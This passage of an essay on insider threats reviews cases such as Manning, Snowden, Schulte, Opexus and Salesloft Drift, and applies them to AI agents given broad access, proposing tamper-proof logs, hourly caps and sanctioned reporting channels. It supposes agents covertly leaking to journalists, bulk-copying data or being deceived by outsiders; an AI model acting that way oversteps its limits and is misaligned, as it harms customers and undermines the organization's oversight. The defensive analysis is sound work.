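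But removing access has to cover more than accounts. Maroochy could have closed every account it had without affecting Boden, who needed only the right equipment and a station number. The case also gives the personnel view some support, because a routine for departing staff is the natural place to collect equipment, change shared passwords and ask what they have installed. This routine may be among the easiest personnel practices to adapt for agents, since it depends so little on psychology.

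An organization can revoke only the access it knows about. Gallo had one piece of software on his employer's network, but an AI agent that has written code and created keys for a year may have left hundreds of items behind. Asking the agent for a list on its last day would mean trusting it to remember and report them all. The organization should instead record, from the agent's first day, what it creates, in a log the agent can't change.

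## How much harm can an insider do by copying what they may read?

Revoking an insider's access doesn't recover the secrets they have already copied. Between 2010 and 2023, four Americans with security clearances copied and leaked secrets. Chelsea Manning and Jack Teixeira needed little more than read access. Edward Snowden and Joshua Schulte had administrator rights, at least for a time. Their employers' own monitoring didn't uncover any of the four leaks.

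### Manning and Teixeira, who could read

Manning went to Iraq in October 2009 as an Army intelligence analyst. According to *United States v. Manning*, the U.S. Army Court of Criminal Appeals' 2018 opinion on her appeal, her work included downloading reports of military incidents and plotting them on maps, and by all accounts she was excellent at it. A year before her deployment she had made a slide show warning soldiers not to post sensitive information on the internet.

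At work, Manning copied thousands of incident reports onto a CD and took it to her quarters. In January 2010, while on leave in Maryland, she uploaded them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. She later sent it a video of a helicopter attack, 700 assessments of Guantanamo detainees and some diplomatic cables. In March she put an unauthorized download program, Wget, on her work computer and used it to copy about 250,000 cables. MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014) puts the total she leaked at more than 700,000 secret documents.

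Manning had brought in rewritable CDs labelled as music, then replaced the music with files. In an online chat that May, she told a hacker called Adrian Lamo that nobody suspected anything because her colleagues were always copying films and songs. She also told him that the information belonged "in the public domain" and that she could have sold it to Russia or China but hadn't. Lamo reported her on 25 May, about four months after her first upload. President Obama later cut her 35-year sentence to the time she had served plus 120 days.

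Teixeira had much less reason to read intelligence. He maintained other people's classified workstations at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts and received a top-secret clearance in 2021 for that work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* describes hundreds of searches unrelated to his duties. From about January 2022, he shared what he found on the chat platform Discord, typing some of it out and posting images of hundreds of documents.

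Other users reshared the material, and the leak became public in April 2023, about fifteen months after it began. Prosecutors said that Teixeira wanted to impress his online friends. His job was technical, but he found the documents by searching for them, which anyone with read access could have done.

### Snowden and Schulte, who could administer

Snowden was a systems administrator for an NSA contractor in Hawaii for most of the time he was copying files. He took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to an August 2016 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General. He gave documents to journalists, and the NSA's surveillance programmes became front-page news in June 2013. He said he acted to protect people's privacy.

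Schulte wrote software for the CIA unit that builds tools for breaking into foreign computers, and he was one of the administrators of a server there. In March 2016 his managers moved him to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. In April he restored his own administrator rights to a project he had left. The managers noticed, warned him and ordered that developers lose such rights altogether. But Schulte had already secretly opened an administrator session, which kept working.

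According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, he used that session on the evening of 20 April to restore his rights, break into the backups and copy the unit's entire archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge on the CIA for how it handled his security breaches. He told the FBI he was not responsible.

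The CIA learned of the theft on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks began to publish. Even then it could not tell how much Schulte had taken. Its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Schulte's 40-year sentence, which also covers child pornography offences, was the longest to date for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case*.

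| Insider | Rights used | Amount taken or disclosed | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | An analyst's reading rights, plus unauthorized software | Over 700,000 documents | About four months | She told Lamo, who reported her |
| Snowden | An administrator's, for most of the period | About 1.5 million documents | About ten months | Journalists published some of the documents |
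| Schulte | An administrator's, which he restored after the CIA had revoked them | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Over ten months | WikiLeaks published |
| Teixeira | Ordinary searches | Images of hundreds of documents | About fifteen months | His posts spread beyond their first readers |

Administrator rights probably let an insider copy more documents, but the number of documents is a poor guide to harm. Teixeira disclosed far fewer than the others, and prosecutors still called the damage to national security exceptionally grave.

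All four cases are known largely because copied material was published. The CIA's task force admitted that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state and nobody had published them, the agency might still not know of the loss. It thought the theft of most data on similar CIA systems might also go unnoticed.

### Why reading rights were enough

Manning's job as an analyst in Iraq was to follow the fighting there, but one of the first cables she leaked came from the US embassy in Reykjavik and concerned a dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands. She could open it because US agencies had come under heavy pressure to share information after the attacks of September 2001, when critics blamed them for keeping it from one another. The NSA later told the Defense Department's auditors that the policy shift from "need to know" towards "need to share" had changed how its computer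 systems had to work.

The CIA's tool developers had a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. They shared administrators' passwords, could see old data indefinitely and kept most of their sensitive tools in one place. The task force blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. The folder holding the finished versions of the tools was better protected, and the task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. This is some evidence that separating the most valuable files works, although the folder was also harder to take because it was several terabytes.

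Copying didn't stand out either, because it was part of the work. Manning's lawyers argued on appeal that she could not have exceeded her authorized access, since she was allowed to read the cables. The judges disagreed because she had used Wget, a program that fetched the cables directly from the server and bypassed the State Department's portal. They added that it would have been "a different issue" if she had clicked through the portal for each of the 75 cables in the charge.

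That distinction between clicking and automated copying is of little use for an AI agent, which may fetch thousands of files during routine work. Its owner would have to decide in advance which files the agent needs for each task. For example, an agent that summarizes attacks in one province does not need cables from Iceland, however it retrieves them.

### The reforms and how they fared

After Manning's leak, Obama issued an order in October 2011 that led to a requirement to monitor what people do on classified networks. Snowden began copying files ten months after the order. In 2016 the CIA network that Schulte stole from still had no such monitoring, although it met all the agency's requirements at the time. The agency had protected its main office network early, but it let the teams that ran specialized systems largely police themselves. Its medical, personnel and security offices also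 did not always combine what they knew about a worrying employee.

The NSA responded to Snowden with 40 measures under the name Secure the Net, and its director wanted them all in place by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress that it had completed 34. The inspector general then visited four sites and examined seven of the measures, all dealing with privileged access.

| Measure | What the inspector general found |
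|---|---|
| New model with tiers of administrators' rights | Effective |
| Count the administrators and remove rights they don't need | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partial, because some high-risk users were left out |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
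| Fewer privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective |

FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) credits the NSA with cutting the number of its administrators, but the auditors reported that the agency did not know how many privileged users it had before the reforms. Officials had counted them in a spreadsheet they no longer had. They took rights away from some users and made them reapply, then reported the resulting count as a reduction. The number then rose steadily.

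The same thing happened with the people allowed to carry data on removable media. The agency's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the breach. In 2014 the NSA asked everyone who wanted this permission to apply, received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of how many people already had it, and declared that it had reduced the number. It kept approving more people for the next twelve months.

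NSA officials replied that they had made great progress quickly while keeping a vast network running, and that no measure can remove the risk entirely. The inspector general accepted the second point. The audit is ten years old, so it is not evidence about the NSA today. Its main lesson is that an organization can carry out a reform and report success without measuring anything. A company that claims to have cut its agents' permissions could make the same mistake if it didn't count those permissions before the cut.

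The two-person measure would have done little to prevent copying in any case, because it controlled who could enter server rooms, and an analyst can read and copy documents without entering one. Requiring a second person to approve each document an analyst opens would halt the work.

Teixeira's superiors twice told him to stop taking notes on intelligence or making "deep dives" into it. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), the Air Force's inquiry found that members of his unit knew he was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action, but it found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was disclosing it. WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) reports that the inspector general concluded that several officials had intentionally not done what the rules required. Better detection would therefore not have helped unless someone acted on the warning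 signs.

### Are leakers whistleblowers?

Manning and Snowden both said the public ought to know what they disclosed. People still dispute whether that makes them whistleblowers, and much of the argument about Snowden concerns his character. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) describes him as a disgruntled employee whose managers had reprimanded him two weeks before he began downloading. Snowden and other critics reject the committee's findings, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). A commentator for Common Dreams (2016) called the published summary one-sided and "aggressively dishonest".

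His mood matters less than whether he had anywhere else to take his concerns, because an angry employee can expose real wrongdoing and a sincere one can expose an informant. A commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists argues that, before he acted, the congressional committees that oversee intelligence had failed to represent the public's concerns about surveillance. If they had done so, it argues, later efforts to limit the surveillance would have been unnecessary. This is a good reply to anyone who says he should simply have trusted the official channels.

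The harder objection to both leakers is how much they copied. Nobody can read 1.5 million documents and judge whether each should be public. Snowden left much of that judgement to journalists. Manning told WikiLeaks that her incident reports contained nothing that would identify a source, and suggested holding them for 90 to 180 days to work out how best to release them. She had evidently thought about the danger, but she left strangers to manage it. The appeal court found that she had no First Amendment right to make the disclosures, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Military Appellate Ct. Op., United States v. Manning* (2018) records.

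An AI agent could face the same choice. Pistillo and colleagues call it "whistleblowing" when a model reports information without telling its developer or the organization using it. Suppose an agent checks a defence ministry's invoices, finds large payments to a company with no staff, and emails a journalist. The company may be a fraud, or it may be cover for a secret operation that the agent was never allowed to know about. A clerk could make the same error, but a clerk can ask a colleague first and has reason to fear prison.

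Forbidding agents to report anything also has a drawback, because a ministry that replaces ten clerks with one agent that cannot report loses ten people who might have reported a fraud. A sensible compromise is to let the agent report to a cleared official outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, but give it no way to send the material anywhere else. Such a report would not be covert, because the ministry would have approved the route. If the official ignored it, the agent could do nothing more. This is a real weakness, given what happened with the oversight committees, but the official would at least have the context to judge whether the payments are what they seem.

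### How much faster is an agent?

A person who needs two minutes to read a cable and works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take just over four years to read the 250,000 cables that Manning copied. An AI agent that needs five seconds per cable would take about two weeks running continuously, and 100 copies sharing the work would take about three and a half hours. These speeds are assumptions, but even an agent ten times slower would be much faster than any person.

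If the server can deliver ten cables a second, a person or an AI with a download program can copy all 250,000 in about seven hours. Manning's program was already copying at machine speed, so *Who Governs the Machine?* overstates what is new when it warns of data theft at speeds no person could match.

Unlike a human who copies files in bulk, an agent can know what it has taken. It could do the sorting in an afternoon that Manning thought might take WikiLeaks months. That could make a leak less harmful, if the agent removed informants' names. It could also make a very small leak much worse, because an agent working for a foreign state could pick out the 20 most useful cables. An alarm triggered by 10,000 downloads would miss that theft, and so would a guard looking for a box of paper.

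The agent still has to get the material out. Manning carried discs to her quarters, but an agent on a network with no outside connection would need a person's help to do the same. An office agent that reads confidential files and also sends email could send the material out itself. Its owner could let it read widely and have a separate program or person check whatever leaves. Limiting who may move data on removable media serves the same purpose, but at the NSA the number of people allowed to do this kept going up.

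### What limits on access leave over

Tighter permissions would have prevented much of this copying. The CIA could have closed Schulte's session, and a technician like Teixeira could have repaired workstations without being able to search for reports on the war in Ukraine. Tighter permissions would have helped less with Manning's incident reports, which she had to download to do her job, because permissions can't let an analyst read reports and also guarantee that she won't disclose their contents.

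The partial-transfer view fits these cases best. Employers also need to notice when someone reads material unrelated to the job, and this part of personnel security should carry over well to agents. It may even work better for them, because an agent's task is usually written down and software can compare it with the log of what the agent opened. Searching for a common motive looks much less promising, since the four leakers had such different motives.

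Still, an owner does need to know what an agent is inclined to do with evidence of wrongdoing. The owner can test this before giving the agent any secrets, by planting convincing evidence of a made-up fraud in a set of test invoices and seeing whom the agent tells.

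## Does one insider's harm grow with the number of customers reached?

The four leakers took secrets from the government they worked for. An insider at a company that serves other organizations can also harm its customers, who didn't choose him and usually can't see what he does. In most of the well-known cases, such insiders harmed a tiny share of the customers they could have reached. But at Opexus, a US government contractor, one engineer deleted about 96 databases in less than an hour.

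### Why support staff can open any account

A customer who has forgotten her password, lost her phone and changed her email address can't prove who she is to an automated system. Someone at the company has to look at her account and decide whether to let her back in. Support workers also handle refunds, reports of impostors and missing orders. Companies therefore build an internal tool, often called an admin panel, that lets a support worker look up a customer by name and view the account, reset its password or suspend it.

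The tool usually has its own credential, with broad rights over the customer database, and its settings determine what each worker may do. A company doesn't know which customers will ask for help tomorrow or which workers will be on shift, so letting every worker open every account is simpler than limiting each one to certain customers. A company with millions of customers needs many such workers and often hires them through contractors. Engineers also get wide access, because when a mailbox won't load, one of them may have to look at the stored data to find out why.

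A tool can be designed more narrowly, so that it opens an account only after the account's owner has asked for help or given permission. Both restrictions slow the work down, and asking permission doesn't work when the owner is locked out.

### Three insiders who picked their targets

On 2 November 2017, President Trump's Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed human error, then announced that a customer support worker had deactivated the account on his last day. The worker, a contractor named Bahtiyar Duysak, later told TechCrunch that he had received a complaint about the account near the end of his final shift and had started the deactivation without expecting it to go through. Twitter had about 330 million monthly users at the time and reported no harm to any other user.

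According to Gawker, which broke the story, a Google engineer near Seattle spied on at least four teenagers in 2010 after meeting them through a local technology group. When one boy wouldn't tell him a girlfriend's name, he found it in the boy's call records on Google Voice, Google's phone service. Google fired him for breaking its privacy rules. His job was to keep Google's services running, and the company said a limited number of people would always need that kind of access. Gmail alone had well over 100 million users, though Google never said how many accounts he could open.

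Shopify runs online shops for other businesses. In September 2020 it announced that two members of its support team had taken order records belonging to fewer than 200 merchants, out of more than a million. The records included shoppers' names and addresses but no complete card numbers.

The number of merchants is a poor measure of how many people the theft affected. Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, announced in January 2021 that Shopify's support staff had exported records on about 292,000 of its customers. Shopify had told Ledger only in December, three months after announcing the theft, so its first count of affected merchants was incomplete.

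### Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a network equipment maker that prosecutors did not name but SecurityWeek identifies as Ubiquiti. In December 2020, he secretly stole gigabytes of the company's data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. TechSpot reports that he took about 155 code repositories. Sharp used a VPN to hide his internet address, but an outage briefly disabled it and exposed his home connection.

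Ubiquiti then had him work on its response to the breach. While doing so, he posed as an anonymous attacker and demanded nearly $2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*. The company did not pay. A few days after FBI agents searched his home in March 2021, he contacted the journalist Brian Krebs, posing as a whistleblower, and claimed that a hacker had gained complete control of Ubiquiti's accounts on Amazon's cloud service. The resulting articles sent the company's shares down by about 20%, a loss of more than $4 billion in market value.

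It is unclear how much access Sharp could have gained to customers' accounts. Ubiquiti said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer information. Krebs's anonymous source replied that there was no evidence because the company had failed to keep the necessary logs, according to the newsletter Last Week in AWS. This would be a fair objection from a reliable source, but the source was evidently Sharp himself, who was lying about who had committed the theft. Nobody has shown that the theft harmed a customer, though Ubiquiti asked its customers to change their passwords.

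Prosecutors described Sharp as a disgruntled employee who was planning to leave and wanted to extort millions. He called the theft an unauthorized security test. The judge told him, according to Slashdot, that it was not up to him "to play God", and sentenced him to six years in prison in 2023.

### The Akhter brothers at Opexus

Opexus supplies software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked there as engineers on systems that manage audits and Freedom of Information Act requests. The company dismissed both in a video meeting on 18 February 2025. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that a government client had discovered the brothers' earlier convictions for hacking.

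Opexus disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., so he failed when he tried to log in five minutes later, but the company left Muneeb's account working. At 4:56, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Muneeb blocked other users from an agency's database and deleted it. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, many of which held records of information requests or sensitive investigative files. That evening he also copied 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) onto a USB drive.

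Some agencies ran the Opexus software on their own servers, so deleting databases at Opexus couldn't destroy the data on those servers. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* reports that the company said it had helped the other agencies restore their data, but according to Claims Journal, some of it was lost permanently. Several agencies told members of the public that requests filed over four days in February had been lost, and at the Export-Import Bank the lost requests spanned a month.

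The harm also spread to people who were not Opexus customers. The indictment alleges that Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords from a public website the company had built for the EEOC. He allegedly tried them on other sites and got into people's email accounts hundreds of times. He also wrote scripts that tested the passwords on a hotel chain's website. An insider can therefore harm more people than the customers he can reach at work.

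A jury convicted Sohaib in 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and trafficking in passwords. Muneeb had already pleaded guilty, on 15 April, to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Muneeb later wrote to the court by hand to try to withdraw his plea. The U.S. Department of Justice first scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. But its case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, updated in July, lists only a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026, without naming the brother.

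### Reach and harm compared

| Insider | Customers within reach | Customers known to be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Duysak, Twitter | Up to about 330 million users | One, for 11 minutes |
| Engineer, Google | Not published, though Gmail alone had well over 100 million users | At least four teenagers |
| Two support workers, Shopify | Up to about a million merchants | Fewer than 200 merchants on the first count, plus their shoppers |
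| Sharp, Ubiquiti | Unknown | None confirmed |
| Muneeb Akhter, Opexus | The agencies, out of more than 45, that stored data with the company | Several agencies, through about 96 databases; no total published |

For Twitter, Google and Shopify, the middle column gives the size of the platform because none of them published what the insider's account could access. The real reach may have been smaller, but the gap between reach and the number affected is still very large. The Shopify workers took records from about one merchant in 5,000, and Duysak affected one user in hundreds of millions.

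Opexus had far fewer customers than Twitter, but one insider harmed a much larger share of them. Inspectors general at more than a dozen agencies looked into the deletions, so perhaps a quarter or more of the company's customers thought they might have lost data.

The number of customers affected by a single action explains an insider's harm better than the total number of customers does. A support tool opens one account at a time, so harming a thousand people takes a thousand deliberate steps. A database may hold every information request an agency has received, and one command could delete them all. The Shopify theft falls between the two, because exporting one merchant's orders exposed all of that merchant's shoppers.

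### Why most of them stopped so early

The insiders mostly had personal reasons that involved only a few people. The Google engineer was interested in teenagers he knew, so the other mailboxes were of no use to him. Duysak was handling one complaint. Sharp wanted his employer to pay for the return of its files, and breaking customers' networks would have given him nothing to sell back. Outsiders who gain control of a support tool may have wider aims, as at Twitter in 2020 and at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

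Lack of time only partly explains why these insiders reached so few accounts. Duysak was minutes from the end of his job, and reading a stranger's messages takes time. But the Google engineer and the Shopify workers could have continued for much longer than they needed to reach a few accounts.

Fear of being noticed probably mattered too. A support worker who opens 10,000 shops in an afternoon will look odd to anyone who checks, and Sharp tried to hide his location. The Akhters had less to lose by being noticed than the others, because they had already lost their jobs. According to the indictment, the deletions went on for 38 minutes after Sohaib predicted, at 5:14, that investigators would raid the house. But Duysak was also leaving his job, and he stopped at one account.

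These explanations are guesses based on what the insiders did. The gap between reach and harm may also be smaller among undetected insiders, since one who quietly copied a little from every customer would be the hardest to catch.

### Which of these limits would hold an AI agent?

Suppose Shopify gives its support work to an AI agent that can access any merchant's shop. The agent has no ex-girlfriend, rival or resented employer, so it lacks the most common motives for insider harm. But those motives also limited the harm to a few people. If the agent has learned to mishandle a certain kind of request, it will probably do so for any merchant who makes that request. The harm could still be limited, because such requests may be rare.

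Time would limit an agent much less than a person. To use invented numbers, a person might help 50 merchants a day, while an agent might help 20,000. If each mishandles one request in a hundred, the person harms one merchant every two days and the agent harms 200 a day. This difference doesn't depend on the agent being less reliable than the person, or on the supplier's other customers having the same problem.

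More harm per day doesn't always mean more harm in total, because the company may notice sooner. If one harmed merchant in ten complains and the company investigates after 100 complaints, the investigation starts once about 1,000 merchants have been harmed. The agent harms that many in five days. The person would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, and would probably have changed jobs by then. If the company takes two more days to stop the agent, it harms another 400 merchants, while the person would harm one more in the same time.

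When merchants can see the harm, how far it spreads depends heavily on how quickly the company responds. Harm they can't see is worse, because a merchant who doesn't know that a customer list has been copied won't complain. An AI agent could copy the lists of every shop before the company had any reason to investigate.

Fear of being caught may not slow an AI agent down either, since it has no career to lose. If the agent is making a mistake, it has no reason to hide it or repeat it less often. This makes the harm easier to find in a log but doesn't limit the total.

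The company can replace some of these missing limits with technical ones:

- It can let the agent open a shop only while that merchant has an open request, which would also have stopped the Google engineer but perhaps not Duysak, who had a complaint to act on.
- It can cap the number of accounts the agent opens or changes in an hour, and require a person to raise the cap.
- It can make deletions reversible for a week, so that 96 commands in an hour leave 96 databases to restore and none to mourn.
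- It can store large customers' data under separate credentials, as the agencies with their own servers effectively did.

None of these depends on whether a person or an agent is using the account. The hourly cap is a bigger drawback with an agent, though, because speed is the reason for using one. A cap of 50 shops a day would make the agent as safe as a support worker but also about as slow.

### Salesloft Drift

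Drift was an AI chat product that businesses put on their websites to answer visitors and pass promising ones to the sales team. To do this, it needed access to other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each business that connected Drift to Salesforce gave it a token that allowed access to those records, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, held all the tokens.

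In August 2025 outsiders used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Salesforce. Salesloft traced the theft to intruders who got into its code repositories between March and June and then into Drift's cloud systems, where they took the tokens. Google's threat researchers dated the main copying to 8–18 August and estimated that more than 700 organizations might be affected. The thieves searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, an internet security company, found 104 of its own access tokens in the text stolen from it and replaced them all.

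The chat model had no part in the theft, and the thieves could have done the same with a calendar program's tokens. Drift belongs with the insider cases because it shows how much access one agent product can accumulate. Each business had approved a single useful connection, and none could see that hundreds of similar tokens were stored in the same place.

It also shows what happens without the personal limits that kept the human insiders' harm small. The thieves wanted data from anyone who had it and could automate the copying, so they had no reason to stop at a few victims. The number of tokens they held hasn't been published, so the share of reachable customers they robbed is unknown. But more than 700 organizations in eleven days is far beyond what Sharp or the Shopify workers did.

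Sharing one supplier helped once the theft was known. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, which cut the thieves off from every customer's Salesforce records without each customer having to act. The cancellation didn't affect the passwords and keys the thieves had already copied, so each customer had to find and change those itself.

Okta, which sells login services, was targeted but lost no data. It had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses, so the stolen token didn't work from the thieves' computers. This rule would not have stopped Drift itself, which connected from an approved address. To guard against misuse by the agent, a company also has to limit how much data the agent can copy.

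### Reach is old, and the human limits may not last

The access view is more convincing here. People at Twitter and Google could reach millions of users long before anyone had an AI agent to do their work. The harm at Opexus was severe because one working account could delete many agencies' records. Separate servers protected agencies regardless of what Muneeb Akhter intended. In the Drift theft, a restriction on where a token would work protected Okta without anyone having to judge motives.

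The scale view is still partly right, whether or not copies of one model would fail together. Companies have tolerated very powerful support tools partly because most of the people using them wanted to harm nobody, or only a few people. That record is poor evidence that the same tools would be safe with an agent that handles thousands of accounts a day, because the agent would have a support worker's permissions without the worker's limits.

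Providers already have most of the data needed to show whether harm rises with reach. For each misuse of an internal tool, their logs should record how many customers' records the account could open, how many it did open, how many customers were harmed and how long the company took to cut off access. Providers would need to publish these figures for both people and agents, including the cases someone stopped early. If agents' mistakes affected as small a share of customers as Shopify's support workers did, the case that harm rises with reach would be much weaker. If the mistakes usually spread until something outside the agent stopped them, hourly caps and separate credentials would be worth using even if they slowed the agents considerably.

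A provider could also test this without putting real customers at risk. It could fill a copy of its support system with 10,000 invented merchants, put an agent with a known fault to work on them, and count how many it harms before the staff notice.

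## Can outsiders turn a trusted insider?

Duysak, Sharp and the Akhters acted for their own reasons, but outsiders can also get an insider to act for them by bribing, threatening or deceiving him. A bribed or threatened worker knows he is betraying his employer, while a deceived worker believes he is doing his job. The distinction matters for AI agents because an agent has no use for a bribe, but an outsider may still be able to fool it.

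The best-documented cases involve bribery or deception. Coercion may be more common than the documented cases indicate, because its victims have good reason to keep quiet. A bribe can also lead to coercion, since whoever paid the worker can threaten to expose him.

### Workers who took money

AT&T let customers pay for expensive phones in instalments and locked the phones to its network. In the summer of 2012 Muhammad Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada, used a false name on Facebook to contact a worker at an AT&T call centre in Washington state. He offered the worker large sums to unlock phones for people who weren't eligible, and asked him to recruit colleagues. According to the US Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, Fahd had his recruits set up fake businesses and write invoices to make the bribes look like ordinary income.

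In spring 2013 AT&T introduced a new system that made it harder for the workers Fahd had bribed to unlock phones. Those workers left or lost their jobs at about the same time, according to The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network*. Fahd then hired a developer to write malware and paid insiders to install it. The malware collected other employees' credentials and details of AT&T's systems, which the developer used to improve the malware. Eventually Fahd could unlock phones himself from Pakistan. The new system worked against his original method, but insiders could still help him get around it.

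AT&T counted 1,900,033 unlocked phones and $201.5 million in payments that customers never made. One insider received $428,500 in bribes over five years, according to the indictment described in the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019). Together, the insiders received more than $1 million, or a little over 50 cents a phone, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *AT&T Employees Took Bribes to Unlock Smartphones* (2019). A judge sentenced Fahd, who led the conspiracy, to 12 years in prison.

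A Saudi official paid Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East and North Africa, for information about a few people. In December 2014 the official met him in London and gave him a watch, which Abouammo later advertised for sale as worth $42,000. After the meeting, Abouammo began looking up private information about several accounts, including at least one influential critic of the Saudi royal family. The official paid $100,000 into a Lebanese bank account in Abouammo's father's name, and another $100,000 after Abouammo had left Twitter. Abouammo replied by asking whether the official wanted any more information from the company. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* gives these details from the trial evidence.

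In the original complaint, which was broader, prosecutors alleged that Abouammo and a second man had obtained personal data from more than 6,000 accounts, including email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can reveal a person's location, according to DW. Saudi officials later made emergency requests to Twitter for information about at least 33 of those accounts. This kind of disclosure may be far more dangerous to a dissident than losing money.

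A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and several other offences, though it acquitted him on five fraud counts. His sentence was three and a half years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Twitter employee sentenced for taking bribes to monitor 'users of interest'* (2022). In June 2026 the US Supreme Court reversed the judgment upholding his conviction for falsifying a document, because he should have been tried on that charge in the district where he falsified it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Venue in White Collar Case Tied to Proscribed Conduct*. The ruling doesn't cast doubt on the evidence about the bribes.

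In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customers' details. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick those customers into sending them money. On 11 May they demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay and estimated its own costs at $180 million to $400 million. In earlier months, Coinbase had noticed some of the workers opening records without a business reason and had dismissed them, but it concluded that these incidents belonged to a single campaign only after it received the demand.

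C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian banks to the central bank's instant payment system. São Paulo police said that an IT employee there, João Nazareno Roque, had sold his login for about R$5,000 and taken another R$10,000 to run commands for the buyers, less than $3,000 in total. On 30 June 2025 thieves used this access to move money out of banks' reserve accounts. One client, BMP, lost about R$541 million, or roughly $100 million.

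### Advertising for insiders

Fahd and the Saudi official each chose a person and approached him. Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included several teenagers, instead posted advertisements on the chat platform Telegram inviting employees of phone companies, software makers and call centres to get in touch. It was willing to pay for a way into the network and didn't need the employee to steal anything. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, reviewed the group's attacks in 2023.

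Advertising on Telegram is safer for the recruiter than approaching an employee in person. A loyal employee who sees the advertisement can report it, but her employer learns only what anyone on Telegram could already see. Employees who reply are considering the offer and are the least likely to tell anyone. A company that relies on staff to report suspicious approaches may therefore receive no report of the one that succeeds.

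### Four employees who were fooled

On 15 July 2020, hackers telephoned Twitter employees, pretending to be from the company's IT department. They persuaded four employees to give up their login details, according to Cooley's (2020) summary of the state regulator's investigation, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*. As the employees typed their details into a fake website, the hackers entered them on the real one. This made Twitter's system send the employees a second security check, which some of them approved.

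Some of the first employees to fall for the calls couldn't open the tools that control users' accounts. According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), the hackers used these employees' logins to read about the company's internal procedures, then called colleagues who did have the tools. An employee with little access was still worth deceiving, because the information available through her login could make the next call more convincing.

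The hackers targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 and opened the private messages of 36. They used the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others to tweet promises to double any bitcoin people sent. They collected a little over $118,000. Several cryptocurrency companies, including Coinbase, limited the loss by blocking payments to the hackers' addresses.

The New York regulator found that Twitter had inadequate access controls and security monitoring, and no chief information security officer at the time. Twitter said that it strictly limited access to its tools and regularly audited permissions. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can audit who holds a permission without checking who is using it. After the attack, Twitter restricted access to the tools so much that it warned users to expect slower support.

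| Case | Price paid to the insiders | Access obtained | Loss | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, from 2012 | More than $1 million | Phone unlocking, then remote control of it | $201.5 million | Not published; the scheme ran for at least five years |
| Twitter, from 2014 | At least $200,000 and a watch | Users' contact details and internet addresses | Critics' private information | Not published; the FBI questioned Abouammo after almost four years |
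| Twitter, July 2020 | Nothing | Tools that control any account | About $118,000, taken from the public | Same day |
| Coinbase, 2025 | Not published by the company | Customers' records | $180 million to $400 million, by its own estimate | Over four months, though it caught some workers sooner |
| C&M Software, 2025 | About R$15,000 | A route into the payment system | About R$541 million at one client | Within hours |

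How much the outsiders paid had little to do with the damage. Roque's bribe was tiny and Twitter's employees received nothing, while the Saudi official paid a very large sum for information about a few critics. The damage depended more on what the insider could access and what the outsider wanted. How soon a case was discovered depended largely on whether the outsiders did something conspicuous, such as tweeting from Barack Obama's account, or something less visible, such as looking up a phone number.

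### The Tesla employee who reported the offer

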